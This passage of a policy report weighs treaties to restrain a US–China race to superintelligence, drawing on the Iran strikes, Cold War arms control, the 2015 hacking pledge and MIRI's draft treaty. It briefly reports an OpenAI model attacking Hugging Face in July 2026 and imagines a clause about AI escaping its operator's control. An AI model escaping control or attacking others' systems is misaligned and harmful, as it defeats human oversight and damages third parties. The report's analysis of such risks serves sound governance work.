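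| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Yes, as self-defence and defence of an ally | Several Council members doubted or denied that it was legal |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, from February 2026 | Yes, as part of a continuing conflict | Divided, with some Western governments in support |

The UN Security Council called the bombing of Osirak a "clear violation" of the Charter in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which it adopted by 15 votes to none, with the United States and China both in favour. The Jewish Independent describes the attack in Syria as legally dubious too, though the reaction to it was milder.

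The attacks of June 2025 were harder to judge, because Iran was closer to a bomb. At the start of that year, American intelligence assessed that Iran could enrich its uranium to weapons grade within days, but was at least a year from fitting a warhead to a missile and had not decided to build one (Galbraith 2025, *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities*). Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. At the Council that day, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes. China, Russia, Pakistan, Algeria, Iraq and Sierra Leone questioned or rejected their legality.

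Reactions were milder when the two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, although the legal case was weaker because the earlier strikes had set back Iran's programme and made the nuclear danger less immediate. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) reports a broad consensus among international lawyers that the new operation was illegal, but finds that governments were surprisingly forgiving. Canada and Australia supported it within hours. Britain, France and Germany said they had taken no part but did not call it unlawful, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). Spain and Italy rejected its legality, and China and Russia condemned it.

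The change since 1981 is real but smaller than the Council's record suggests. The United States voted to condemn Israel over Osirak, whereas it could have vetoed any resolution against its own attacks. Governments also had reasons to be lenient that were unrelated to preventive war. Iran had killed many thousands of protesters in January 2026, and some governments probably feared angering Trump.

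The American justification did not assert a general right to attack dangerous weapons programmes either. In the United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz described the operation as the latest stage of an ongoing armed conflict. He cited Iranian attacks since 1979 and the defence of Israel, American forces and shipping. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, Israel defend strikes at UN as Iran alleges 'war crime'* (2026) reports that on the first day of the war he told the Council the world had long agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon. That principle was specific to Iran, and he based it on earlier UN resolutions.

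Some supporters admitted that the attack broke the rules. Belgium's foreign minister said that it did not comply with international norms but was justified for global security. The Just Security analysis calls this attitude "illegal but legitimate" and finds the same reasoning in Western reactions to the Kosovo war. It also considers whether states are reviving an older right of self-preservation, which in the nineteenth century let them put survival above ordinary legal duties. That doctrine would be the most useful one for a state facing a rival's superintelligence, but the analysis warns that any government could abuse it.

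No rule permitting preventive attacks has emerged. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the excuses are evidence that the old norm survives, because a government that calls an attack illegal but justified still accepts that the law forbids it. But governments have become less willing to condemn a breach when the victim is unpopular and the attacker is powerful.

### Why AI would be a harder case

A precedent set by attacks on Iran would be hard to extend to China, which has nuclear weapons, a Security Council veto and many trading partners that would hesitate to approve an attack on it. China also opposed the strikes in 2025 and 2026, so it would have to abandon its stated view of the UN Charter to accept a right to sabotage AI projects by force. It might do so if it feared an American superintelligence enough. According to the Just Security analysis, some states that condemned the 2026 attack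 had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine when it began, so their legal positions may depend on who is attacking whom.

Iran had also promised not to build a bomb when it joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 as a state without nuclear weapons. The day before Israel attacked in 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its duties to inspectors. Governments that sympathised with the attackers could therefore say they were upholding an existing rule, whereas no treaty forbids a bid for superintelligence.

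Only the first of Hendrycks and Khoja's two changes has thus occurred with nuclear weapons. Most states have accepted for decades that they should not acquire the bomb, but they have not accepted that others may attack them if they try. If AI follows the same pattern, a ban on bids for superintelligence could come into force while preventive attacks remain illegal.

A binding ban would do more to give sabotage a legal basis than repeated covert operations would. If China bound itself not to start a recursion and then started one, the United States could take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use in proportion to another's breach. Countermeasures cannot include force, but they might include some cyberattacks. Corn and Jensen see little opening for them now, because AI research does not usually break any rule. A joint political statement would not change this,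 because breaking it would breach no legal duty. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would go further than allowing countermeasures and openly authorize attacks on violators.

Iran's experience also gives little reason to hope that attacks will lead to cooperation. In July 2026 the UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Security Council that there had been a "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's nuclear programme since the February attacks, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). In October Iran was still keeping inspectors out of its damaged sites, and the IAEA referred its case to the Council, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Referred Iran's File to Security Council* (2026). Iran's government had not come to see the attacks as legitimate enforcement either. Its ambassador demanded in November that the United States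 end its "war of aggression", according to *Iran tells UN Security Council to stop reversing roles* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster, Press TV. Iran is one case, and its relations with the IAEA were bad before the bombing. But MAIM relies on both sabotage and inspections, and a state that has just been attacked has an obvious reason to turn inspectors away.

### A promise to stay vulnerable

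If attacking another state's AI projects is unlawful, states will be reluctant to promise to leave their own projects open to attack. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings against fortifying data centres, because a state that could not be stopped would have less reason to hold back from a bid for superintelligence.

Events in Iran support their concern. According to Galbraith, the United States dropped ground-penetrating bombs on two of the nuclear sites in June 2025, but struck only the surface of the third, Isfahan, because it was reportedly too deep even for these bombs. Before the 2026 attack, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, accused Iran of rebuilding its programmes at new sites that Israel would be unable to hit. Israel appears to have treated this as another last chance to strike. Hardening can therefore provoke the attack it is meant to prevent, though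 a Chinese official could also learn from Isfahan that building deep underground protects a site.

Hendrycks and Khoja would take hardening data centres while refusing to talk as proof of belligerence. The refusal to talk is better evidence than the hardening, which may have an innocent explanation. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, starting serious fires, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that customers lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and that the Emirati sites were still not working normally ten days later. There is no public evidence that American forces were using the data centres. A company that added stronger roofs and air defences after these strikes would be protecting itself against Iran, but the same defences would make it harder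 for China to sabotage a training run.

Armed forces have their own reasons to want data centres protected. According to the Just Security analysis, an enemy may lawfully attack a data centre that runs military AI in wartime. The United States and Israel hold that a whole building can be a target even if soldiers share it with civilians. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. A president who promised to leave such companies' data centres open to attack, in order to discourage a bid for superintelligence, might also leave American forces exposed in a war over Taiwan.

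A promise to remain vulnerable to sabotage would be easy to attack in Congress. Opponents could say that the president had guaranteed Beijing the ability to destroy America's most valuable companies. Lawyers would worry that the promise could look like consent to sabotage, since consent is an exception to the ban on the use of force, and they would probably insist on a clause denying consent. Each government would then have to stay open to an attack that the other had no right to make. The superpowers accepted this arrangement for missiles in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

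Mazarr wants the opposite rule, arguing that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike. He would have the United States hide, disperse and fortify parts of its AI infrastructure, and exchange pledges with China not to attack. Frelinger and Mueller also want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. Governments would find such a rule much easier to sign, since each could protect its own companies and would give up only an attack that is probably illegal anyway. But the rule would remove the threat that was supposed to deter bids for superintelligence, and a state could make one from behind its new defences.

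The two approaches might overlap in a few places. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests that nuclear powers could decide, tacitly or openly, that some kinds of tampering with AI connected to nuclear weapons are off limits. Corrupted data might destroy the safeguards that keep such a system under control, which would endanger the saboteur too. A rule like this would still let a state disrupt a training run.

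A government might also accept a narrower limit on hardening, such as a promise not to put large training centres deep underground, while keeping the right to defend them against drones, thieves and hackers. Companies would lose little, because building underground is slow and expensive. But the promise would mainly keep the centres vulnerable to missiles, and cyber sabotage would still become harder as ordinary computer security improved.

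## What happened when rivals wrote down their restraint before?

Rivals have agreed to written limits on their competition before. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. In 1972 the two superpowers promised to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. That year they also signed a ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke. More recently, the United States and China promised not to hack companies for commercial gain, and 38 countries have pledged not to blow up satellites in missile tests.

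Of these texts, only the 1972 missile treaty formalized an existing, unspoken practice, in which both rivals left each other's spy satellites alone. The others began with a public declaration, a threat, or one country's decision to stop.

### Nuclear tests

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific with a force of about 15 megatons, almost twice what its designers had expected. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and people living on a nearby atoll. Talks on a test ban began the following year. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, an official history, the main obstacle throughout was how to check that nobody was testing in secret.

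The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued in 1956 that nobody could hide a nuclear explosion, so a simple promise not to test would enforce itself. President Eisenhower replied that in a country as vast as the Soviet Union, only the largest tests were sure to be noticed. Each was right about some tests, and the eventual treaty banned only the kinds that were hard to hide.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first paused nuclear testing without signing anything. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests but would be free to resume if others carried on. The United States and Britain carried on, and later offered to stop for a year at a time on certain conditions. The Soviet Union then tested again until 3 November, after which none of the three tested for almost three years. Each government had made its own declaration, with its own conditions.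 At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States no longer considered itself bound but would give notice before testing. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did.

France had not promised to stop testing, and it tested four bombs between February 1960 and April 1961. In May 1961 the Soviet Union warned that further French tests might compel it to resume its own. France, the United States and Britain had held no tests since that warning, but on 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume. It exploded a bomb two days later, and the United States followed within two weeks.

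The Soviet Union therefore left the moratorium openly rather than cheating in secret. It had kept its freedom to leave, and a third country had given it an excuse. It must also have prepared during the moratorium, since nobody can organise a nuclear test in two days. A pause in AI development could end the same way if one side spent it installing chips and then used a company in a third country as its excuse to leave.

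Meanwhile, negotiators had been trying to design an inspection system. In 1958 experts from both sides proposed 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land, ten on ships, and visits to places where instruments could not tell an explosion from an earthquake. Data from American underground tests then showed that the proposed methods worked less well than the experts had believed. The two sides argued over who would run the posts and whether Moscow could veto an inspection. The Soviet Union would accept at most three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States insisted on at least seven.

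The two sides could not agree on whether to allow three inspection visits or seven, though a simple example suggests the difference was small. If 100 tremors a year looked suspicious and one was a bomb, inspectors who picked tremors at random would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 7 per cent chance with seven. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, and even a small risk of exposure might have deterred a government, but neither number could have made detection certain.

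The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union got around their dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the 1963 test ban. The United States and Britain had proposed banning only atmospheric and underwater tests as early as April 1959, according to the IAEA, and in August 1962 they offered to ban all tests except underground ones, without inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected this offer, then called for much the same thing in July 1963. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text in ten days. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

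The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's borders. It bans even peaceful explosions in the other three environments, because nobody could tell them from weapons tests without further controls. An AI treaty would probably have to be just as broad. A cap on training runs, for example, would have to cover a model meant for medical research as well as one meant for a bid for superintelligence, since the two might look identical from outside.

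The signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 125 parties today. But France and China stayed out, and the superpowers kept developing weapons through underground tests. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, thinks the treaty did little to limit their arms race, though it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The treaty's preamble promised further negotiations towards a ban on all tests, but when other countries tried to extend the treaty to underground tests in 1991, the United States made clear it would block them.

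A partial ban on AI could follow this model by covering the large training runs that outsiders can detect and leaving out small experiments. It would be easier to agree on than a full ban. However, underground testing never gave either superpower a decisive advantage, while small AI experiments might if they led to methods that made a large training run unnecessary.

### Spy satellites and missile defences

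By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were photographing each other from orbit. The Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane in 1960, and it also complained about spy satellites until it had its own. After that, each side tolerated the other's satellites. The line between satellites and aircraft was conspicuous in Schelling's sense, because a satellite passes over every country in its path, while an aircraft has to enter a particular country's airspace.

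The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, turned this tolerance into an obligation. Each side would check the other's compliance by "national technical means of verification", and would neither interfere with the other's means nor deliberately hide things from them. An agreement on offensive missiles from the same year has the same clause, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints. The ABM Treaty does not define the phrase or mention satellites, so neither government had to describe its satellites. It also did not require either side to change its existing building practices, so a factory that already had a roof could keep it.

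In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites they used to monitor each other. This was relatively easy to write down because both sides already had satellites and both would lose if they started destroying them. Protecting the satellites also let each side check that the other was keeping to the treaty's limits on missile defence. The treaty limited defences because a country with a good one might be tempted to strike first and shoot down whatever came back, and its rival would build more missiles to make sure that enough got through.

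At first each country could defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A protocol in 1974 reduced this to one area. Launchers and large radars are easy to count from space, but some equipment was ambiguous. A radar built to give early warning of an attack might also guide interceptors, for example, and a missile built to shoot down aircraft might be good enough to shoot down warheads. The negotiators handled these cases with rules about things that could be observed:

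- New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, where they would be much less useful for a national defence.
- Neither side could test other kinds of missile "in an ABM mode", meaning against the sort of target that a missile defence would face.
- Neither side could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
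- Defences that relied on new physical principles could not be deployed until the two sides had agreed specific limits on them.

A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, dealt with compliance questions and ambiguous situations, among other tasks, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security.

Negotiators on AI could borrow several of these ideas. The rule on radars replaced a question about their purpose, which satellite images could not settle, with one about their location and direction. A limit on the cables between groups of chips would do something similar. The rule on new physical principles suggests a possible way to handle unforeseen methods, although a new kind of missile defence would be much easier to notice than a new training algorithm.

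The Soviet Union broke the radar rule by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty survived this, but ended when the United States used its withdrawal clause, which let either side leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. By then the Soviet Union had been gone for a decade, and Russia was much weaker.

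The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, a good record for an agreement between enemies. Its six months' notice of withdrawal was enough only because a national missile defence takes many years to build. If the United States gave notice under an AI treaty and started an intelligence recursion the day the notice expired, China would have half a year to prepare for a recursion that might finish within months. A forbearance agreement would need a longer notice period, or limits that kept both sides further from a bid.

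Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states leave their data centres unfortified, for which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is only a partial precedent. Under the treaty, the superpowers left themselves open to retaliation, but, as Mazarr objected, neither could disarm the other with a first strike.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 the United States unexpectedly announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme, and by 1972 it had destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union resisted until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the two superpowers removed on-site inspections and a ban on research from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force from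 March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but includes no way to check compliance.

At the end of 1971, while diplomats were finishing the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of them run by a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

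Western governments got an inside account only in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. The convention had by then been in force for more than fourteen years. This should temper hopes that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project. Even if the Soviet programme had employed only 10,000 people, one such defection in fourteen years would mean that each employee had roughly a one in 140,000 chance of coming forward in a given year, far lower than the 0.5 per cent in the earlier example of a project with 1,000 staff.

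Exposure did not end the programme either. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about it up to fifteen times. Soviet documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it, although his own military was also lying to him. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed and promised to close it, but he did not replace the officials who had run it. That September Russia agreed to give access to its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

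The Americans had also made their own restraint harder to trust. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After the 1969 announcement, messages sent through a double agent claimed that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Officials at the White House and the CIA learned of this only in 1971 and had it stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision to cheat. But part of the US government had been telling the Soviet Union that the president's sincere promise was false, and the treaty gave Moscow no way to check.

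The West came through this unharmed, partly because the weapons added little to what the Soviet Union could already do. Their delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and any attack would have risked nuclear war. Fourteen years of undetected cheating on a ban on superintelligence might do the cheater's rivals serious harm.

### Commercial hacking

The agreement most like a possible US–China deal on AI came after a threat of US sanctions. For years Chinese hackers had been stealing designs and trade secrets from American companies. The US government accepted that states spy on each other for national security, and did so itself, but it considered it unacceptable to steal secrets to help one's own companies. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with such thefts. By the summer of 2015 it was preparing sanctions, shortly before Xi Jinping's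 first state visit to Washington. Segal and Laskai recount in *A New Old Threat* that Beijing then sent one of its most senior officials, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that would meet twice a year. They did not agree on a way to check compliance, as the title of Mussington's *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.–China Cybersecurity Agreement* (2015) suggests.

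Two months later the leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, adopted the pledge in almost the same words, and China made similar promises to Britain, Canada and Australia. Burke (2021) argues in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* that the G20 would probably not have agreed if the United States and China had not done so first. This spread looked like the start of one of Finnemore and Sikkink's cascades.

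The evidence on compliance is mixed. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye, reviewed 72 hacking groups that FireEye believed were based in China or working in its interests, and counted 262 break-ins since early 2013. Segal and Laskai report that the number active in a month fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. In June 2016, Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought Beijing was keeping its word.

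But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributes the decline to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers, and American pressure. It also saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. Its figures cover only the attacks it could detect, so some of the apparent decline could be due to hackers becoming more careful.

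American officials later gave similar accounts. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) found that Chinese hacking continued, but at lower volumes than before September 2015. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was violating the agreement, although attacks had dropped "dramatically", according to the South China Morning Post. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein called the alleged thefts a violation of China's promise (U.S. Department of Justice, *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*).

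Violations were hard to prove because the pledge depended on why a government stole something. *Careful what you wish for* (2018), from the Australian think tank ASPI, found fairly little evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement. A government that hired a private contractor could say it had not "knowingly" supported a theft. If hackers took plans for a satellite navigation system, the government could say it wanted them for the army. An AI agreement that forbade states to seek "a decisive advantage" would have the same weakness, since each government could describe its largest project as commercial or defensive.

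Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of the hacking. Beijing may never have intended to stop, and may only have moved the work from noisy military units to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have kept the pledge until Trump's tariffs and restrictions on Chinese companies left it with little to gain from it. Burke adds that Xi may have seen the pledge as a personal understanding with Obama that ended when Obama left office. The pledge achieved little if Beijing never meant to stop, but if Beijing stopped and then changed its mind, it worked for as long as the relationship was worth protecting. The public evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

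This case is encouraging for MAIM in one respect, because a credible threat got China to accept a written rule on technology within weeks, including a distinction Beijing had previously rejected. But the threat was sanctions, which the United States could impose at little risk to itself. Neither side could verify compliance with the resulting text, and within about three years American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

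### Anti-satellite missiles

The United States last destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008. In April 2022 it promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up at their targets instead of waiting in orbit. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) says the promise "solidifies" a policy that had been implicit since 2008. This is a second example of unspoken restraint becoming a public rule, but only one side had practised it.

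The commitment not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests draws an unusually clear line, because a satellite either breaks up or it doesn't. China's test in January 2007 produced more than 3,500 pieces of trackable debris, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit eighteen years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Many governments and companies track such debris, so nobody could hide a test. American officials called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

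By 2025, 37 other countries had made the same promise, but none of them had ever destroyed a satellite this way. Only four countries have: the United States, Russia (including the Soviet Union), China and India. Of these, only the United States has made the promise. When the UN General Assembly voted in December 2022 to encourage such pledges, China and Russia voted against and India abstained. The number of pledges therefore overstates the strength of the norm, because most of the states whose restraint matters have not joined.

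The rule may have looked too favourable to the United States. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the country has an outsized interest in limiting debris because it relies so heavily on satellites, and that it has not said since the Cold War that it wants a dedicated anti-satellite missile. The rule also leaves it free to test one without hitting a real satellite. *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that a ban would favour every state that is active in space. If so, China and Russia would lose little by signing, and their refusal may have more to do with who wrote the rule and what it leaves out. Both have long promoted a broader treaty against weapons in space.

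Meanwhile, the competition has moved to weapons the pledge does not cover. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged that it was operating weapons in orbit, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). On 2 December the Pentagon said China had recently tested a space-based weapons system, as Euronews' *China recently conducted space weapon test, Pentagon says* (2026) reports. Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* also notes that the American pledge has never become statute, so a president could drop it.

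### Comparing the cases

Five chosen cases can illustrate how written restraint succeeds or fails, but they cannot prove what causes it. Each was chosen because it ended in a text, so rivals who tried and failed to agree are missing. The judgements in this table are also rough:

| Agreement | Was the line conspicuous? | Could others see a breach? | What would a secret breach gain? | Were the rivals near parity? | How it fared |
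|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Little | Roughly, though the US had more weapons | Lasted, but testing moved underground |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Mostly | Mostly | Little at first | Yes | Lasted 30 years, then the US left |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | No | Something, but not dominance | Yes, in nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union cheated from the start |
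| US–China hacking pledge, 2015 | No | Sometimes, and late | Valuable secrets, but not dominance | Both were skilled, but US companies had more to steal | Hacking fell, then partly returned |
| Anti-satellite pledges, from 2022 | Yes | Yes, at once | Nothing, as a test can't be secret | Roughly, but the US relies more on satellites | China, Russia and India stayed out |
| **A forbearance agreement** | Partly | Only for large projects | Possibly dominance | Close in models, not in chips | |

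The two agreements with the best records, on nuclear tests and missile defence, set fairly clear limits, and others could see breaches of them. The two that a party broke or probably broke had neither feature. But these features are evidently not enough to make rivals join, because the anti-satellite pledge has both and the rivals it was meant for have not signed.

What each side gave up may explain the difference. The United States had already abandoned biological weapons, said that it did not steal secrets for its companies, and had stopped shooting down satellites. In each case it asked others to accept a limit that barely changed its own behaviour, and they cheated, lapsed or declined. With nuclear tests and missile defences, both superpowers gave up something they were doing or planned to do. Beijing could reasonably ask for an AI agreement in which both sides do the same. A ban on recursion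 might meet that demand, but a freeze that preserved the American lead would not.

Parity seems to matter less for signing an agreement than for keeping it. The United States and China signed the hacking pledge although they had very different things to lose, while the ABM Treaty ended after the Soviet Union had collapsed. If either the United States or China pulled far ahead in AI, it might likewise come to see an agreement as an unnecessary restriction.

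The answers to the first two questions would depend on what a forbearance agreement limited. Large data centres resemble the launchers and radars limited by the ABM Treaty, in that satellites could count them. Research on algorithms is more like research on germs, which a government can carry out in ordinary-looking buildings under a civilian name.

The agreement would score worst on how much a state could gain from a secret breach. In all five cases, a country that discovered a breach could still respond. The United States resumed nuclear testing within two weeks, protested about Krasnoyarsk until the Soviet Union gave way, and charged Chinese hackers. After a successful bid for superintelligence, the other side might have no useful response, so inspectors would have to discover a breach before the bid succeeded. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence would arrive in many small steps,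 inspectors would have more time, and the older agreements would be a better guide to what could work.

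## What would a written commitment say?

American and Chinese negotiators could write down anything from a promise to report accidents to a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The table gives imagined clauses for five texts, from the least demanding to the most:

| Text | Sample clause | What it would help with | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | "If an AI system escapes its operator's control and enters computers in the other country, the operator's government shall report this within 24 hours of learning of it." | Telling an accident from an attack | Any limit on development |
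| Joint statement | "Neither side will conduct or permit AI research in which no person chooses the experiments or approves the training of new models." | The threshold, in part | Checking who complies |
| Understanding against hardening | "Neither side will build or permit a data centre for training AI more than ten metres underground." | Keeping large projects open to sabotage | What those projects do |
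| Shared information | "Every 90 days, each side will give the other the location and chip count of every data centre with more than 10,000 H100s or their equivalent." | Seeing large projects | Hidden sites, and any limit on development |
| Verified cap | "Neither side will use or permit more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and each will admit inspectors to its listed data centres within 24 hours." | The threshold and visibility, for large training runs | Better methods and small sites |

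None of the five texts reduces what a state would gain by winning the race to superintelligence. A government that expects to win would sign the first without much thought and resist the last.

### From accident reports to lists of data centres

A duty to report accidents would be the easiest to agree on, because the two governments already have a channel for it. But each government would first have to hear about an accident from its own companies. Suppose the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had attacked a Chinese company instead. Washington would have had a day to tell Beijing, but that day would have started only when OpenAI told Washington, and an embarrassed company might wait. Each country would therefore need a law requiring its companies to report accidents quickly.

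The same text could let each side ask questions. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself. If Beijing saw large numbers of chips arriving at an American site, it could ask what they were for before assuming they were part of a bid for superintelligence. This small addition would extend the channel to cover such suspicions as well as accidents.

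The joint statement comes closest to forbearance. It names two decisions that people must make, so it is more definite than a promise of "human control". A company could still comply by employing someone to approve whatever the AI proposed, and no inspector would check. The statement would be useful mainly at home, where a president could cite it when asking Congress to regulate AI research, and officials who wanted to stop a project could point out that the government had promised not to run it.

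Scher and colleagues imagine a first joint declaration on responsible AI development and deployment, though the promises they list concern only how AI is used. The two leaders would promise not to use AI for certain purposes, and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. These promises would build on the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. The promise on cyberattacks would also restrict the sabotage that MAIM relies on, since cutting the power is an obvious way to stop a data centre.

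An understanding against hardening would have the political problems described earlier, because it asks each country to stay open to attack. The MIRI draft gets some of the same effect by requiring each country to keep its large groups of AI chips at a manageable number of sites that inspectors could reach, perhaps within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Scher and colleagues note that concentrated chips are also easier to disable, which strengthens deterrence by denial. A president could defend the inspection rule to Congress as a way to catch Chinese cheating. But a site that inspectors can easily reach could still have thick walls and air defences.

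Lists of data centres have a good precedent in the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic weapons. They could do so safely because each also had submarines at sea that the other could not easily find. A country that listed all its large data centres would have no such hidden reserve. The first list could therefore be limited to sites that companies had already announced, which would reveal little and let each government check the other's honesty against satellite pictures.

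Later, the two sides could notify each other before large training runs. Scher and colleagues include this in a possible second stage, along with confidential yearly reports on the most consequential AI systems. The reports would leave out the models themselves and their algorithms. A state planning a secret bid would be the least likely to send a notice, but if a rival discovered a large unannounced run, it could point to a specific broken promise.

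### A draft treaty

A verified cap would need lists, inspectors and a way to settle disputes. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the fullest attempt to supply them. MIRI released the fifteen-article draft in November 2025, and Scher and colleagues republished the paper in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

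The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In that version, a council of fifteen states made most decisions by majority vote, so either superpower could have been outvoted on whether to inspect its own data centres. In the November draft, the two countries are the council's only initial members, and it can act only if both agree.

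A technical body would track chips and monitor training day to day. Its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Either the United States or China could block that approval, and so prevent a permanent cut to the cap even if a new algorithm had made it too loose.

Taiwan complicates any such agreement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues would copy the arrangement Taiwan already has for nuclear non-proliferation. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

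### What the draft bans

Under Article I, each country promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. It also promises not to permit work that would "materially advance" towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so a second rule treats any unauthorised development above the draft's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated purpose. This avoids the weakness of the 2015 hacking pledge, which required accusers to show why a government had stolen something.

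The limits are as follows:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with inspectors' approval and approved methods |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
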